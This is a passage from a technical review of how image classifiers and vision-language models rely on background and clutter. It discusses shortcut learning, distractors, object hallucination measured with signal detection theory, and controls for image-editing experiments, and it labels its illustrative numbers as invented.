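| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

The shortcut's advantage almost disappears by the end of training when clusters are tight, but lasts when they are spread out. Lim and colleagues therefore dispute that the maximum-margin tendency is the only major cause of shortcut learning. They show that with a strong enough penalty on large outputs, cross-entropy training gives the same boundary as squared error, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut.

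Some of this lasting reliance may be justified. The weights in the table minimise average squared error for a linear model, so the model predicts as well as a linear model can on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that the dependence can improve predictions as long as the data distribution stays the same. In Puli and colleagues' case, by contrast, the shortcut could not improve predictions because the target cue already predicted the label perfectly.

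Lim and colleagues' evidence from ordinary networks is weaker. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, labels based on the shortcut matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so a close match is less surprising. They also acknowledge that eigenvalues can be a poor guide to a feature's final influence, because moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

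### What the data supply and what the learner decides

A network's preference for available cues determines which correlations it relies on, but the correlations come from the training data, so the data are also partly to blame for shortcuts. A network cannot learn a shortcut that does not predict the label in training, and the simulations with balanced groups show how much can change when the correlation is removed.

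How much a network relies on a cue depends on both how well the cue predicts the label and how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the reliability of the background varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on birds with matching backgrounds and fell on those with mismatched ones, by much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Accuracy on the mismatched birds rose, although the background still predicted the label just as well.

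People who collect pictures can influence which cue a network learns by how they frame the object, as well as by balancing the backgrounds. But they cannot predict which cue it will learn just by counting how often each one matches the label, because this also depends on how easily the network can extract each cue.

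## When added clutter raises accuracy and when it favours the wrong answer

Training largely determines how much a network relies on context, but the effect on its answers also depends on the pictures it is given. Adding objects to a picture usually lowers accuracy. Accuracy can rise if the added objects reveal the answer, the cluttered pictures are easier in some other way, or the clutter makes a picture more like the training data. Higher accuracy in clutter is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises the target better. The same clutter can also lead it to report things that aren't there.

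### The usual cost of clutter

In human vision, *crowding* is the difficulty of recognising something out of the corner of the eye when other things are close to it, even if they don't cover it. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) looked for a similar effect in small image networks. They trained the networks to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each alone on a black background, then tested them with other characters, called flankers, beside the digit. Accuracy fell as they added flankers or moved them closer. They attribute the effect of distance mainly to *pooling*, a step that keeps only the strongest signal from each neighbourhood, which mixes signals from the digit and nearby flankers.

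Odd digits lowered accuracy slightly more as flankers than characters from other alphabets did, which suggests that similarity to the target mattered. But letters in unusual typefaces lowered it most, although they look less like the targets than odd digits do. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the letters having more edges and about twice as many white pixels, which implies that a distractor can also lower accuracy by being conspicuous.

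Clutter also explains part of why leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in varied positions and rooms. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 of the photographs and ran six classifiers on the boxed areas alone. Their accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

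Removing clutter that had confused the classifiers explains only part of that gain. Cropping also enlarges the object, as it did in the camera-trap pictures, and it removes an ambiguity. A classifier that answers "mug" for a photograph of a banana next to a mug has named something in the picture, but is marked wrong because the only correct label is "banana". In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the study, Borji (2020) adds that the classifiers had been trained on less cluttered pictures than these. He also estimates that cropping would still leave an accuracy gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet, so clutter was only one of the difficulties.

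These networks are old, and they had to pick one label for a whole picture or find a digit without being told where it was. Newer models can answer questions about a particular object, which makes it easier to test how the object's surroundings affect the answer.

### Objects that reveal the answer

Merlo and colleagues built the COOCo dataset to vary how well an object suits its scene while changing little else. It has 18,395 images based on 1,862 photographs without people or animals. In each photograph, they used software to erase one object and paint in another of similar real-world size. They graded the fit by how close the object's name is to the scene's name in a standard set of word vectors, which place words with related meanings near each other. As a control, they replaced objects with others of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop. Models named these at least as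 accurately as the originals, so the editing itself did not make objects harder to name.

They then added random noise to the object, its surroundings or both. The table gives the accuracy of one small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, with noise at half the maximum strength.

| Object in the marked region | No noise | Noise on surroundings | Noise on object | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 88.9% | 44.3% | 47.4% |
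| New object of the same kind | 85.5% | 86.1% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Replacement that suits the scene | 51.8% | 52.1% | 15.4% | 24.2% |
| Replacement that suits it moderately | 38.3% | 38.7% | 9.9% | 15.2% |
| Replacement that suits it badly | 37.6% | 37.3% | 4.2% | 9.7% |

When the object was noisy, accuracy fell much less if the object was the expected one, and the same was true on average across all the models. This would fit models that name whatever usually appears in such a place.

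The last two columns allow a more direct test, because the object is equally noisy in both and only the surroundings differ. For objects that suited the scene badly, clear surroundings cut accuracy from 9.7% to 4.2%. In some cases, the scene led the model to misidentify an object it could otherwise have recognised. Clear surroundings did not help with the original, expected objects either. Accuracy on these was 44.3% with clear surroundings and 47.4% without. This may be because half-strength noise leaves enough of the scene visible to suggest the usual object. The originals may also be common things that a model tends to guess anyway.

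At full strength, the noise hides much more of the object. Clear surroundings then raised this model's accuracy on the originals from 20.0% to 22.8%, but lowered it on new objects of the same kind from 25.3% to 22.2%. Merlo and colleagues conclude that congruent context helps when the object is obscured, and a different score, averaged over all their models, supports this conclusion at this noise level. For the small model, however, the evidence that the scene misleads is stronger than the evidence that it helps.

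Hiding the surroundings also affected some models differently from others. On average, it helped most with badly fitting objects, but the small model gained nothing on those. Its largest gain, about 5 points, was on the originals, whose surroundings should have been useful. This is possibly because the prompt gave the object's position as coordinates, and filling the rest of the image with noise made it obvious which object the question was about. If so, some of the other models' gains may also have come from a clearer question rather than the removal of a misleading scene.

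Merlo and colleagues repeated the tests on VISIONS, a set of photographs in which other researchers had placed real objects in suitable and unsuitable rooms. The small model named 37.9% of the suitable objects and 22.7% of the unsuitable ones, so the effect of an object's fit with the scene does not depend on the object being painted into the image. The model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes, were also higher for unsuitable objects, even when the model named them wrongly. Its errors are therefore unlikely to come simply from overlooking the object.

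Whether the surrounding scene helps or hinders object recognition can depend on the model. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed two VLMs an object either in its original photograph or alone on grey, and asked them to choose its name from eight options. Removing the scene raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL3.5's from 91% to 76%.

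The answer options in this test favoured a model that uses the scene. One was the correct object, and each of the other seven was typical of a different kind of scene, such as a forest or a kitchen. A model could often find the answer by identifying the scene and choosing the object that belonged there. Both models identified the scene with over 96% accuracy when Vilas and colleagues asked them to. InternVL's 15-point gain may therefore come largely from eliminating objects that did not fit the scene. LLaVA's loss is more surprising, because it could identify the scene but evidently did not use it to choose the object. A test of how much the scene helps a model perceive the object would need wrong options that suit the scene as well as the right one does.

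Adding objects to a picture is a closer match to clutter in everyday scenes than removing the background. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, did this with 4,050 pictures from ImageNet-9, using an image generator to add up to four objects to each. They tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The added objects were of three kinds:

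- Aligned: a birdcage in a picture of a bird.
- Conflicting: a birdcage in a picture of a vehicle.
- Irrelevant: a television or an umbrella in either picture.

Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. In Qwen3-VL, the model with the most fully reported results, four conflicting distractors did the most harm, while four aligned ones did little or none. This fits the odds rule, since a birdcage in a picture of a vehicle is evidence for the wrong answer, "bird". Aligned objects did not noticeably raise accuracy, probably because each picture had one clear subject and left little room for improvement.

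Bae and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the visual details it mentioned belonged to conflicting distractors, and above 97% when less than a fifth did. This is partly expected, because a model that has already mistaken a distractor for the main subject will go on to describe it. But accuracy improved when they prevented the model from attending to those details as it produced its final answer, so the descriptions probably contribute to the errors. Telling the models to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's features raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

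On a second set of pictures, which contained diagrams for mathematics problems, extra geometric figures lowered accuracy, though less than unrelated tables did. Bae and colleagues suggest that the tables may have done more harm because they are unusual in such problems. A second circle does not help answer a question about the first one, whereas a birdcage makes a bird more likely. Congruent clutter raises accuracy only if it is related to the answer, not just to the topic.

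### Cluttered pictures with less to count

Experimenters can isolate the effect of clutter by adding objects to a picture and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. Comparing cluttered photographs with tidy ones is less reliable because the two sets may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

In *CountQA*, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) asked 15 VLMs questions such as "How many lemons are there?" about 1,001 photographs the researchers had taken. They counted the objects on the spot, where they could walk around to check for hidden ones. They marked each photograph as either focused, with a clear subject and few distractions, or cluttered. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 42.9% of the time.

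Seven of the 15 models did better on the cluttered photographs than on the focused ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 35.7% on cluttered photographs and 32.8% on focused ones. Tamarapalli and colleagues think this is probably because the cluttered photographs had fewer objects to count, 11.5 on average compared with 15.7, but they did not test this explanation. Models are much better at counting small numbers of objects, so the easier counts could outweigh the effect of the clutter.

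We can check whether it would be enough. The benchmark gives each model's accuracy for different ranges of count, but not how many focused and cluttered questions fall in each range. We made up the split in the last two columns of the table so that it matches the total number of questions in each range and of each kind, which we calculated from the published percentages.

| Objects to count | Accuracy of o4-mini | Focused questions (invented) | Cluttered questions (invented) |
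|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 54.0% | 90 | 197 |
| 6–10 | 39.4% | 225 | 343 |
| 11–20 | 25.2% | 225 | 220 |
| 21–50 | 17.2% | 111 | 81 |
| 51 or more | 5.6% | 26 | 10 |
| All | 34.4% | 677 | 851 |

If typical counts in the five ranges are 3, 8, 15, 29 and 75, the averages come to 15.7 for focused pictures and 11.4 for cluttered ones, close to the real figures. Now suppose that clutter makes no difference, so o4-mini has the same accuracy on both kinds of picture within each range. Its overall accuracy is the average of the second column, weighted by the number of questions:

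- Focused: (90 × 54.0 + 225 × 39.4 + 225 × 25.2 + 111 × 17.2 + 26 × 5.6) / 677 = 31.7%
- Cluttered: (197 × 54.0 + 343 × 39.4 + 220 × 25.2 + 81 × 17.2 + 10 × 5.6) / 851 = 36.6%

The cluttered pictures would score 4.9 points higher even if clutter had no effect. They actually scored only 2.9 points higher, so with this split, clutter would have lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about 2 points at any given count.

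The same adjustment makes other models look worse. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 33.4% on focused pictures and 29.2% on cluttered ones, a loss of about 4 points. If clutter had no effect, the model's accuracy in each range and the invented split would imply a gain of more than 3 points. The loss due to clutter would then be nearly 8 points.

A different split between focused and cluttered pictures would give different numbers. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap for all the models, including o4-mini. The average object counts for the two groups are also hard to reconcile with the overall average of 12.1, because about 44% of the questions are about focused pictures, which would put the overall average at about 13.4.

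Results under a looser scoring rule offer some independent support for this explanation. When Tamarapalli and colleagues accepted any answer within 10% of the true number, o4-mini did better on the focused pictures (47.6%) than on the cluttered ones (44.2%). A 10% margin makes no difference for counts below 10 but allows an error of 3 in a count of 30, so it helps most on pictures with many objects. We would expect this reversal if the focused pictures had more objects to count. A direct test would compare focused and cluttered pictures with the same number of objects to count.

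### Clutter that resembles the training scenes

Clutter might also help by making a test picture more like the training pictures. A network trained only on cluttered kitchen tables may handle an empty one badly, even if nothing in the clutter indicates the right answer.

Volokitin and colleagues trained some of their networks on digits with a flanker on each side, always 120 pixels away. These networks recognised digits with flankers at that distance better than isolated digits. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. The networks had adapted to one particular arrangement rather than to clutter in general, which is a problem for attempts to make networks robust by adding random clutter during training.

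The flankers were randomly chosen odd digits, which the networks never had to recognise. They gave no information about which even digit stood between them, so the gain must have come from the familiar arrangement.

A similar effect may occur in robots. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) tested two models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They gave the models two tasks in a simulator, putting a spoon on a towel and putting a carrot on a plate, with 0 to 18 distractors on the table.

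On the carrot task, success rose slightly with a moderate number of distractors, then fell as more were added. The instruction already named the carrot and the plate, so the other objects added no information about what to pick up. Song and colleagues suggest that moderate clutter was closer to the object-filled scenes in the models' training data. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure the clutter in the training data or retrain a model on tidier scenes to see whether the best number of distractors changed.

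The rise may also be partly due to chance. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts, so a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. In another test, success fell steadily as distractors were added, then rose from 68% with three to 75% with four, for no obvious reason.

Song and colleagues' own method, which finds the distractors in the camera image and paints over them with plausible background, provides some further evidence. On the carrot task, it consistently lowered success, as we would expect if the clutter had been useful. But they point out that the painting can leave flaws that distort the scene. The way the gaps are filled also affects success. On the spoon task, using a flat average colour instead of a realistic background lowered it from 77.5% to 56.5%. The lower success on the carrot task could therefore come from the painting rather than from the missing clutter.

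The type of clutter mattered greatly in the spoon task. With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon in looks or use, such as forks and spatulas, one of the models succeeded in only 43.0% of attempts, compared with about 85% with no distractors and slightly more detailed instructions. Painting over the distractors raised success to 77.5%. Any benefit a busy table may have is small compared with the harm from objects that the robot can mistake for the target.

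### Several objects, one piece of evidence

A fork near a spoon causes errors because the two look alike. Clutter can also favour a wrong answer it doesn't resemble, by making the scene more typical of places where that answer is right. This risk is higher when a model treats several related objects as independent evidence.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of rooms, 200 show bathrooms. Half of the bathroom pictures include a toothbrush, and none of the pictures of other rooms do. Sinks, mirrors and towels each appear in 90% of the bathroom pictures and 10% of the others. Within each of these two groups, the three objects appear independently of one another. A model must predict whether a picture contains a toothbrush.

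Before the model uses any other object, the odds that a picture contains a toothbrush are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A sink appears in 90% of pictures with a toothbrush. It also appears in 90 of the 100 bathrooms without a toothbrush and in 80 of the 800 other rooms, which is 170 out of 900, or 18.9%. Seeing a sink therefore multiplies the odds of a toothbrush by 0.9 / 0.189, or about 4.8. A mirror or a towel on its own would multiply them by the same amount.

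If the model multiplies the odds by 4.8 for each of the three objects, it assigns a very high probability to a toothbrush. But the objects are evidence of a toothbrush only because they are evidence of a bathroom, and half of the bathrooms have no toothbrush, so the correct probability cannot rise above 50%.

| Objects seen | Correct probability of a toothbrush | Probability if each object counts separately |
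|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 10% | 10% |
| Sink | 35% | 35% |
| Sink and mirror | 48% | 72% |
| Sink, mirror and towel | 50% | 92% |

The mistake can outweigh the visual evidence. Suppose the shelf where a toothbrush would be looks empty, and that such a view is ten times as common when there is no toothbrush. With the sink, mirror and towel all present, the correct probability of a toothbrush falls to 9%, but the model that counts the objects separately still gives 55% and outputs "yes". With only the sink, both calculations give 5%, so adding the mirror and towel causes the wrong answer.

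The example assumes that a model combines evidence in this way, and VLMs may not. But there is good evidence that a single object can suggest a whole scene. When Vilas and colleagues showed LLaVA one object on a grey background, it chose the right scene from eight options 58.6% of the time, and another scene where that kind of object occurs about 27% of the time. Even when it misidentified the object, it chose the right scene 41.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Each object in a room may therefore make the model more confident about what kind of room it is. Unless the model allows for the overlap in this evidence, it will overestimate how likely the room's other usual contents are.

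### Hits and false alarms

VLMs sometimes report objects that aren't in the picture, an error called *object hallucination*. Vilas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which VLMs reported objects that were absent but would be expected in the scene. A test limited to objects that are present can't detect such errors and may even reward them.

Background helps models find objects that are present. In *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Tomita, Hayashi and Kaneko (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether particular objects were in photographs. It correctly said "yes" for 89.2% of the objects that were present. When they masked everything except the object, this fell to 71.8%, and the drop was largest for small objects. When they left the background visible at a tenth of its normal strength, the figure was 86.7%, so some of the drop may have come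 from the odd look of an object on a blank background.

These figures are *hit rates*, the share of present objects that the model reports. A higher hit rate could mean that the model detects objects better or just that it reports them more readily. To tell which, we also need the *false alarm rate*, the share of absent objects that the model reports.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each picture gives the model some amount of evidence for the object, and that the model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from picture to picture along one bell curve when the object is absent and along another, equally wide but higher on average, when it is present. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

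d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

Suppose a model looks for toothbrushes in sparse bathrooms and then in cluttered ones, with these invented results:

| | Sparse scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 85% |
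| False alarm rate | 10% | 35% |
| Accuracy if a toothbrush is always present | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy if half the pictures have one | 80% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.42 |

d′ is 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81 for the sparse scenes and 1.036 − (−0.385) = 1.42 for the cluttered ones. The model is therefore worse at telling pictures with a toothbrush from pictures without one when the scenes are cluttered, even though its accuracy rises by 15 points on a test where every picture contains a toothbrush.

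The clutter lowered the threshold and also made the two kinds of picture harder to tell apart. At the old sensitivity, a hit rate of 85% would come with a false alarm rate of about 22%, but the actual false alarm rate is 35%.

Whether clutter seems to help then depends on the share p of test pictures that contain a toothbrush. Accuracy is 0.7p + 0.9(1 − p) in sparse scenes and 0.85p + 0.65(1 − p) in cluttered ones. The two are equal at p = 0.625, so clutter appears to help when more than 62.5% of the pictures contain a toothbrush and to hurt when fewer do.

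The false alarms must also come from suitable target-absent controls, which here are cluttered bathrooms without a toothbrush. If the testers had instead asked whether the bathrooms contained a giraffe, the model would rarely have said "yes", and the false alarm rate might have stayed at 10%. Combined with the hit rate of 85%, that would give a d′ of 2.32, so sensitivity would seem to have risen when it had fallen. Hollingworth and Henderson made a similar criticism of the early experiments on people.

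The choice of absent objects also limits what Tomita and colleagues' results can show. In one version of their test, they dimmed the parts of each picture that a second model had judged less relevant to the question. LLaVA's hit rate rose from 89.2% to 92.4%, while its false alarm rate fell from 16.7% to about 15%. d′ rose from 2.20 to 2.46, so the model was not just answering "yes" more often. But they chose the absent objects at random from a fixed list, so most of them probably had little to do with the scene. The result does not show whether the model would still report an absent toothbrush in a picture of a sink, a mirror and a towel.

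## Detecting reliance by changing the input

Researchers test whether a score depends on context by changing the context and leaving the target unchanged, as Pfungst did with Hans. This is harder with photographs, because an edit usually changes more than the tester intended.

### Five changes to a picture

The tester scores the model on unedited pictures and then makes these changes to the same pictures:

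1. Keep the object and remove the context, for example by painting everything around a cow grey. A lower score proves that the model did better with the original surroundings than with grey paint. It doesn't prove that the surroundings were evidence, because the paint may do harm of its own.
2. Keep the context and remove the object. A score above guessing proves that what remains carries information about the label and that the model can extract it. It doesn't prove that the model uses this information when the object is in view.
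3. Keep the object and swap the context, such as grass for sand. If the answers change, something about the swap affected them even though the object was fully visible. It could be the sand, but it could also be the pasting, or any change of scenery.
4. Add unrelated clutter without covering the target. A lower score proves that the model doesn't fully ignore irrelevant material. The cause could be what the added objects are, or just that there is more to process.
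5. Ask about a target that is absent from a scene that suits it. A "yes" proves that the model can report the target without seeing it. Some models say "yes" too readily about anything, so the tester must also ask about absent objects that don't suit the scene.

A small change in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that a network doesn't rely on the edited cue, because gains can offset losses. If accuracy falls by two points, the network may have gone from right to wrong on two pictures in a hundred, or on twelve while going from wrong to right on ten others. The tester can count the changes in both directions by comparing the network's answers on each edited picture and its original.

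### Available information and used information

Suppose two networks sort pictures into ten equally common classes, so that guessing would get 10%. These are their invented scores:

| Test pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 90% | 90% |
| Object alone, on a blank background | 75% | 75% |
| Context alone | 40% | 40% |
| Object in a misleading context | 55% | 88% |

The 40% score shows that the context carries information, as the background-only scores on ImageNet-9 did. Only the last row shows whether the networks use that information when they can see the object. Network B's accuracy hardly falls, but Network A's drops from 90% to 55%. For Network A, at least 35 in every hundred pictures therefore go from right to wrong, although the object is still in full view.

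Network A recognised the object in 75% of pictures with a blank background, but in only 55% with the misleading context. So in at least 20 pictures in every hundred, the object alone was enough for a right answer, but the misleading context made the answer wrong.

Pasting may still cause some of the 35-point drop. A tester can check this by pasting the objects onto other backgrounds of their usual type. If Network A scored 84% on these images, about 6 points of the drop would come from pasting and from changing the background at all, and the other 29 from changing the type of background.

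Language researchers have had the same argument about the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier. Many people took their scores to mean that models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that such models do use the premise, even against strong cues in the hypothesis. (The "context" in the title is the premise, which is part of the target signal as this reference uses the term.) They took examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer.

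These models therefore resembled Network B, but not all models do. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the idea to more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs still relied on the partial cue, depending on the task and data. A blind baseline gives researchers a reason to run the swap, but they can't use it to predict the result.

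### Why the object-alone score is ambiguous

The drop from 90% to 75% does not necessarily mean that context contributed 15 points. Network B also loses 15 points on a blank background, even though misleading backgrounds hardly affect it. It may handle blank backgrounds badly because its training images included none.

Real networks have this problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. For a picture of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. A photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the pattern of the holes. Once a quarter of a picture was missing, the predictions had little to do with what remained.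 They also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which is hard to explain as a loss of useful evidence.

Jain and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to black out patches during training so that the network learns to handle missing regions. This greatly reduced the problem in the ResNet, but a tester who retrains a network is no longer measuring the original one. The second is to leave patches out of the input altogether, which works only for vision transformers because they process a picture as a set of patches and can run without some of them. With patches left out, the transformer they tested mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one.

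A blank background can also raise a score, as plain white did for the people in Davenport's experiment. The object-alone score therefore combines the effects of removing the background's evidence, adding an unusual blank and making the object easier to find, and these effects can partly cancel out. Trying several fills, such as grey, noise and a blurred version of the scene, shows roughly how much the fill matters.

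### Traces of the edit

Swapping the background avoids leaving a blank area, but it introduces other artifacts, such as sharp outlines, odd lighting, or a strip of the original background around the object. Software that fills holes with plausible detail can also introduce new cues. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a program trained on ordinary photographs might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

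The general solution is a control picture that goes through the same processing without the change under study. *Noise or Signal* used backgrounds from the object's own class as this kind of control. For a benchmark on detecting faked photographs, *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) gives each kind of fake its own control. If the subject was pasted onto another photograph, the control pastes it onto a resampled copy of its original photograph. If an image generator made the new background, the control passes the original picture through the part of the generator that compresses and rebuilds images, then restores the subject.

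A simpler control is to tell the editing program to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 examples. Having the same program remove an object shifted the model's answer probabilities by about 0.06 more than this control did, on a scale from 0 to 1, under both ways of prompting the model. The changes the program makes even when told to make none therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the control leaves no hole to fill, so it can't detect flaws in the filling.

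Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used *placebo edits* to control for the filling. A placebo edit erases and fills a patch of background as large as the object. On two small VLMs, this typically changed the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5, while erasing the object changed them by a factor of roughly 16 to 45.

Their main experiment has a neater control, which needs no second edit. They erased every instance of an object from 100 photographs and left the things that usually accompany it. They then asked whether the object was there, and also asked about an unrelated object that had never been there. A model's reliance on context is the difference between the two error rates:

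reliance = (error on the erased object) − (error on the unrelated absent object)

Suppose researchers erase a microwave from a picture of a kitchen, then ask a model whether the picture contains a microwave and whether it contains a giraffe. If the model answers "yes" 35% of the time for the microwave and 5% for the giraffe, its reliance is the difference, 0.30. Both questions are about the same edited picture, so general damage to the image and a tendency to answer "yes" affect both.

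A shadow left where the microwave stood would affect only one of them. Mohammad and Younis ran an object detector over the 100 edited pictures, and it still found the erased object in 20. Excluding those 20 lowered the average reliance of 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, so traces of the erased objects may account for about a sixth of the measured reliance. The models' ranking barely changed. The detector may have inferred some of the objects from their surroundings, in which case some of the 20 pictures were valid tests.

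A tester can also check each edit before using it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that was supposed to change and accepts the edited picture only if the pixels changed enough inside it and very little outside. This check catches edits that also alter the rest of the picture, but it can't catch a shadow left behind outside the region, because those pixels are supposed to stay the same.

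The best support for testing with edited pictures is that the results carry over to ordinary ones. Mohammad and Younis compared 18 models and found a rank correlation of 0.78 between reliance in the edited pictures and false alarms on unedited photographs when the models were asked about absent objects that suited the scene. The correlation was weaker on a set of web images that other researchers had collected to provoke false alarms, where a model's general tendency to say "yes" was the better predictor.

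### Swaps between types and within a type

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used a same-type control on a large scale. They studied models that may decline to answer when unsure, to find out whether the background affects a model's confidence. They tested three models that classify a picture by matching it with short descriptions: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and Google's SigLIP.

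They cut out the 5,794 test birds from Waterbirds and made four composites of each, 23,176 in all, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. Some swaps changed the type of background, from land to water or the reverse. The control swaps replaced one land scene with another, or one water scene with another. For each swap, they measured the change in the model's *margin*, the score for its original answer minus the score for the other kind of bird. They then divided the average size of the change for swaps between types by the average size for swaps within a type.

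| Model | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

All three ratios are clearly above 1, so the type of background matters. But swaps within the same type also moved the margin, by 60% as much as swaps between types for OpenAI's CLIP and 72% as much for SigLIP. Without this control, a tester would have attributed the whole effect to the difference between land and water. Sahoo and colleagues had set the standard that the whole interval should lie above 1.5. SigLIP missed it in this version of the test, where the descriptions named 200 species of bird, but met it when they said only "waterbird" and "landbird".

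The ratios measure changes in confidence, and a margin can shrink a lot without changing the answer. They also ignore whether the margin rose or fell. Suppose replacing one lake with another raises the margin by 2 for half the birds and lowers it by 2 for the rest, so the average size of the change is 2. If a forest lowers every bird's margin by a further 2, the changes become 0 and −4, and their average size is still 2. The ratio would be 1 even though every bird's margin is lower with the forest than with the second lake.

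The change in accuracy shows whether the new background helped or hurt the model. Moving birds from a mismatched background to a matching one raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models, two sets of descriptions and two groups of birds. Moving birds the other way lowered accuracy in all 12.

Sahoo and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal effect as qualified, because scenes vary in more than their type and the composites contain artefacts. They add that artificial changes of background may differ from natural ones. A same-type control doesn't remove every artefact. For example, a fringe of leaves left around a cut-out bird would blend into another forest but stand out against a lake, which could exaggerate the effect of swaps between types.

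### Extra pictures and extra length

Tests that add clutter need a different control, because added objects also give the model more to process. Huynh and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with distractor images, using 9,052 multiple-choice questions with up to five distractors each. They kept the wording of each question the same, put the right option in every position in turn, and averaged the results.

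Huynh and colleagues found that adding one distractor image lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and adding five lowered it by 13.3, averaged over three models and five test sets. They then replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, which take up just as much of the model's input. One black image lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and five lowered it by 3.2. They attribute the remaining 10.1 points of the five-distractor drop, or about 76% of it, to the content of the distractors.

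Averaged over the test sets, the share was between 69% and 81% for each model. For one model on a counting test, however, it was only 24%, so most of that loss came from length. For another model on a test about the sizes of objects, it was 119%, because the black images slightly raised accuracy.

The effect of "content" can also include confusion about which picture the question is about, because a model can dismiss a black image more easily than a real photograph. Huynh and colleagues tried to remove this confusion by naming the right picture in the prompt. With five distractors, this recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost. But with one distractor, the same prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 74.2%. The new wording itself seems to do some harm, so the 2.3 points probably understate the benefit of knowing which picture matters.

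The result also depends on the distractors being irrelevant. If the question is about a wineglass and another picture contains one, a wrong answer might come from a reasonable reading of the question. For one test set, Huynh and colleagues could exclude such pictures using exact records of what each image contained. For three others, they asked a VLM whether a candidate picture could support an answer. If the VLM missed a relevant picture, the resulting wrong answers would count as distraction. Separate pictures also only roughly approximate a crowded scene, where clutter can touch or cover the target.

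### When nobody can edit the pictures

When pictures are hard to edit convincingly, or a tester has only the results of somebody else's test, the tester can compare pictures that already differ in context but are alike in everything else that matters. In *stratification*, which Dawood and colleagues used with tumours, the tester groups pictures of similar difficulty into strata and compares contexts within each stratum. In *matching*, the tester pairs each picture with the most similar one from the other context, in effect using very small strata.

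Here are invented results for 1,100 pictures of cows:

| Size of cow in picture | On grass | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% of 800 | 90% of 20 |
| Small | 70% of 200 | 60% of 80 |
| All | 90% of 1,000 | 66% of 100 |

The overall gap is 24 points, but the cows elsewhere are mostly small, and small cows are harder to recognise anywhere. To remove the effect of size, we average the gaps within the strata, using the same weights for both contexts:

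adjusted gap = w₁ × (95 − 90) + w₂ × (70 − 60)

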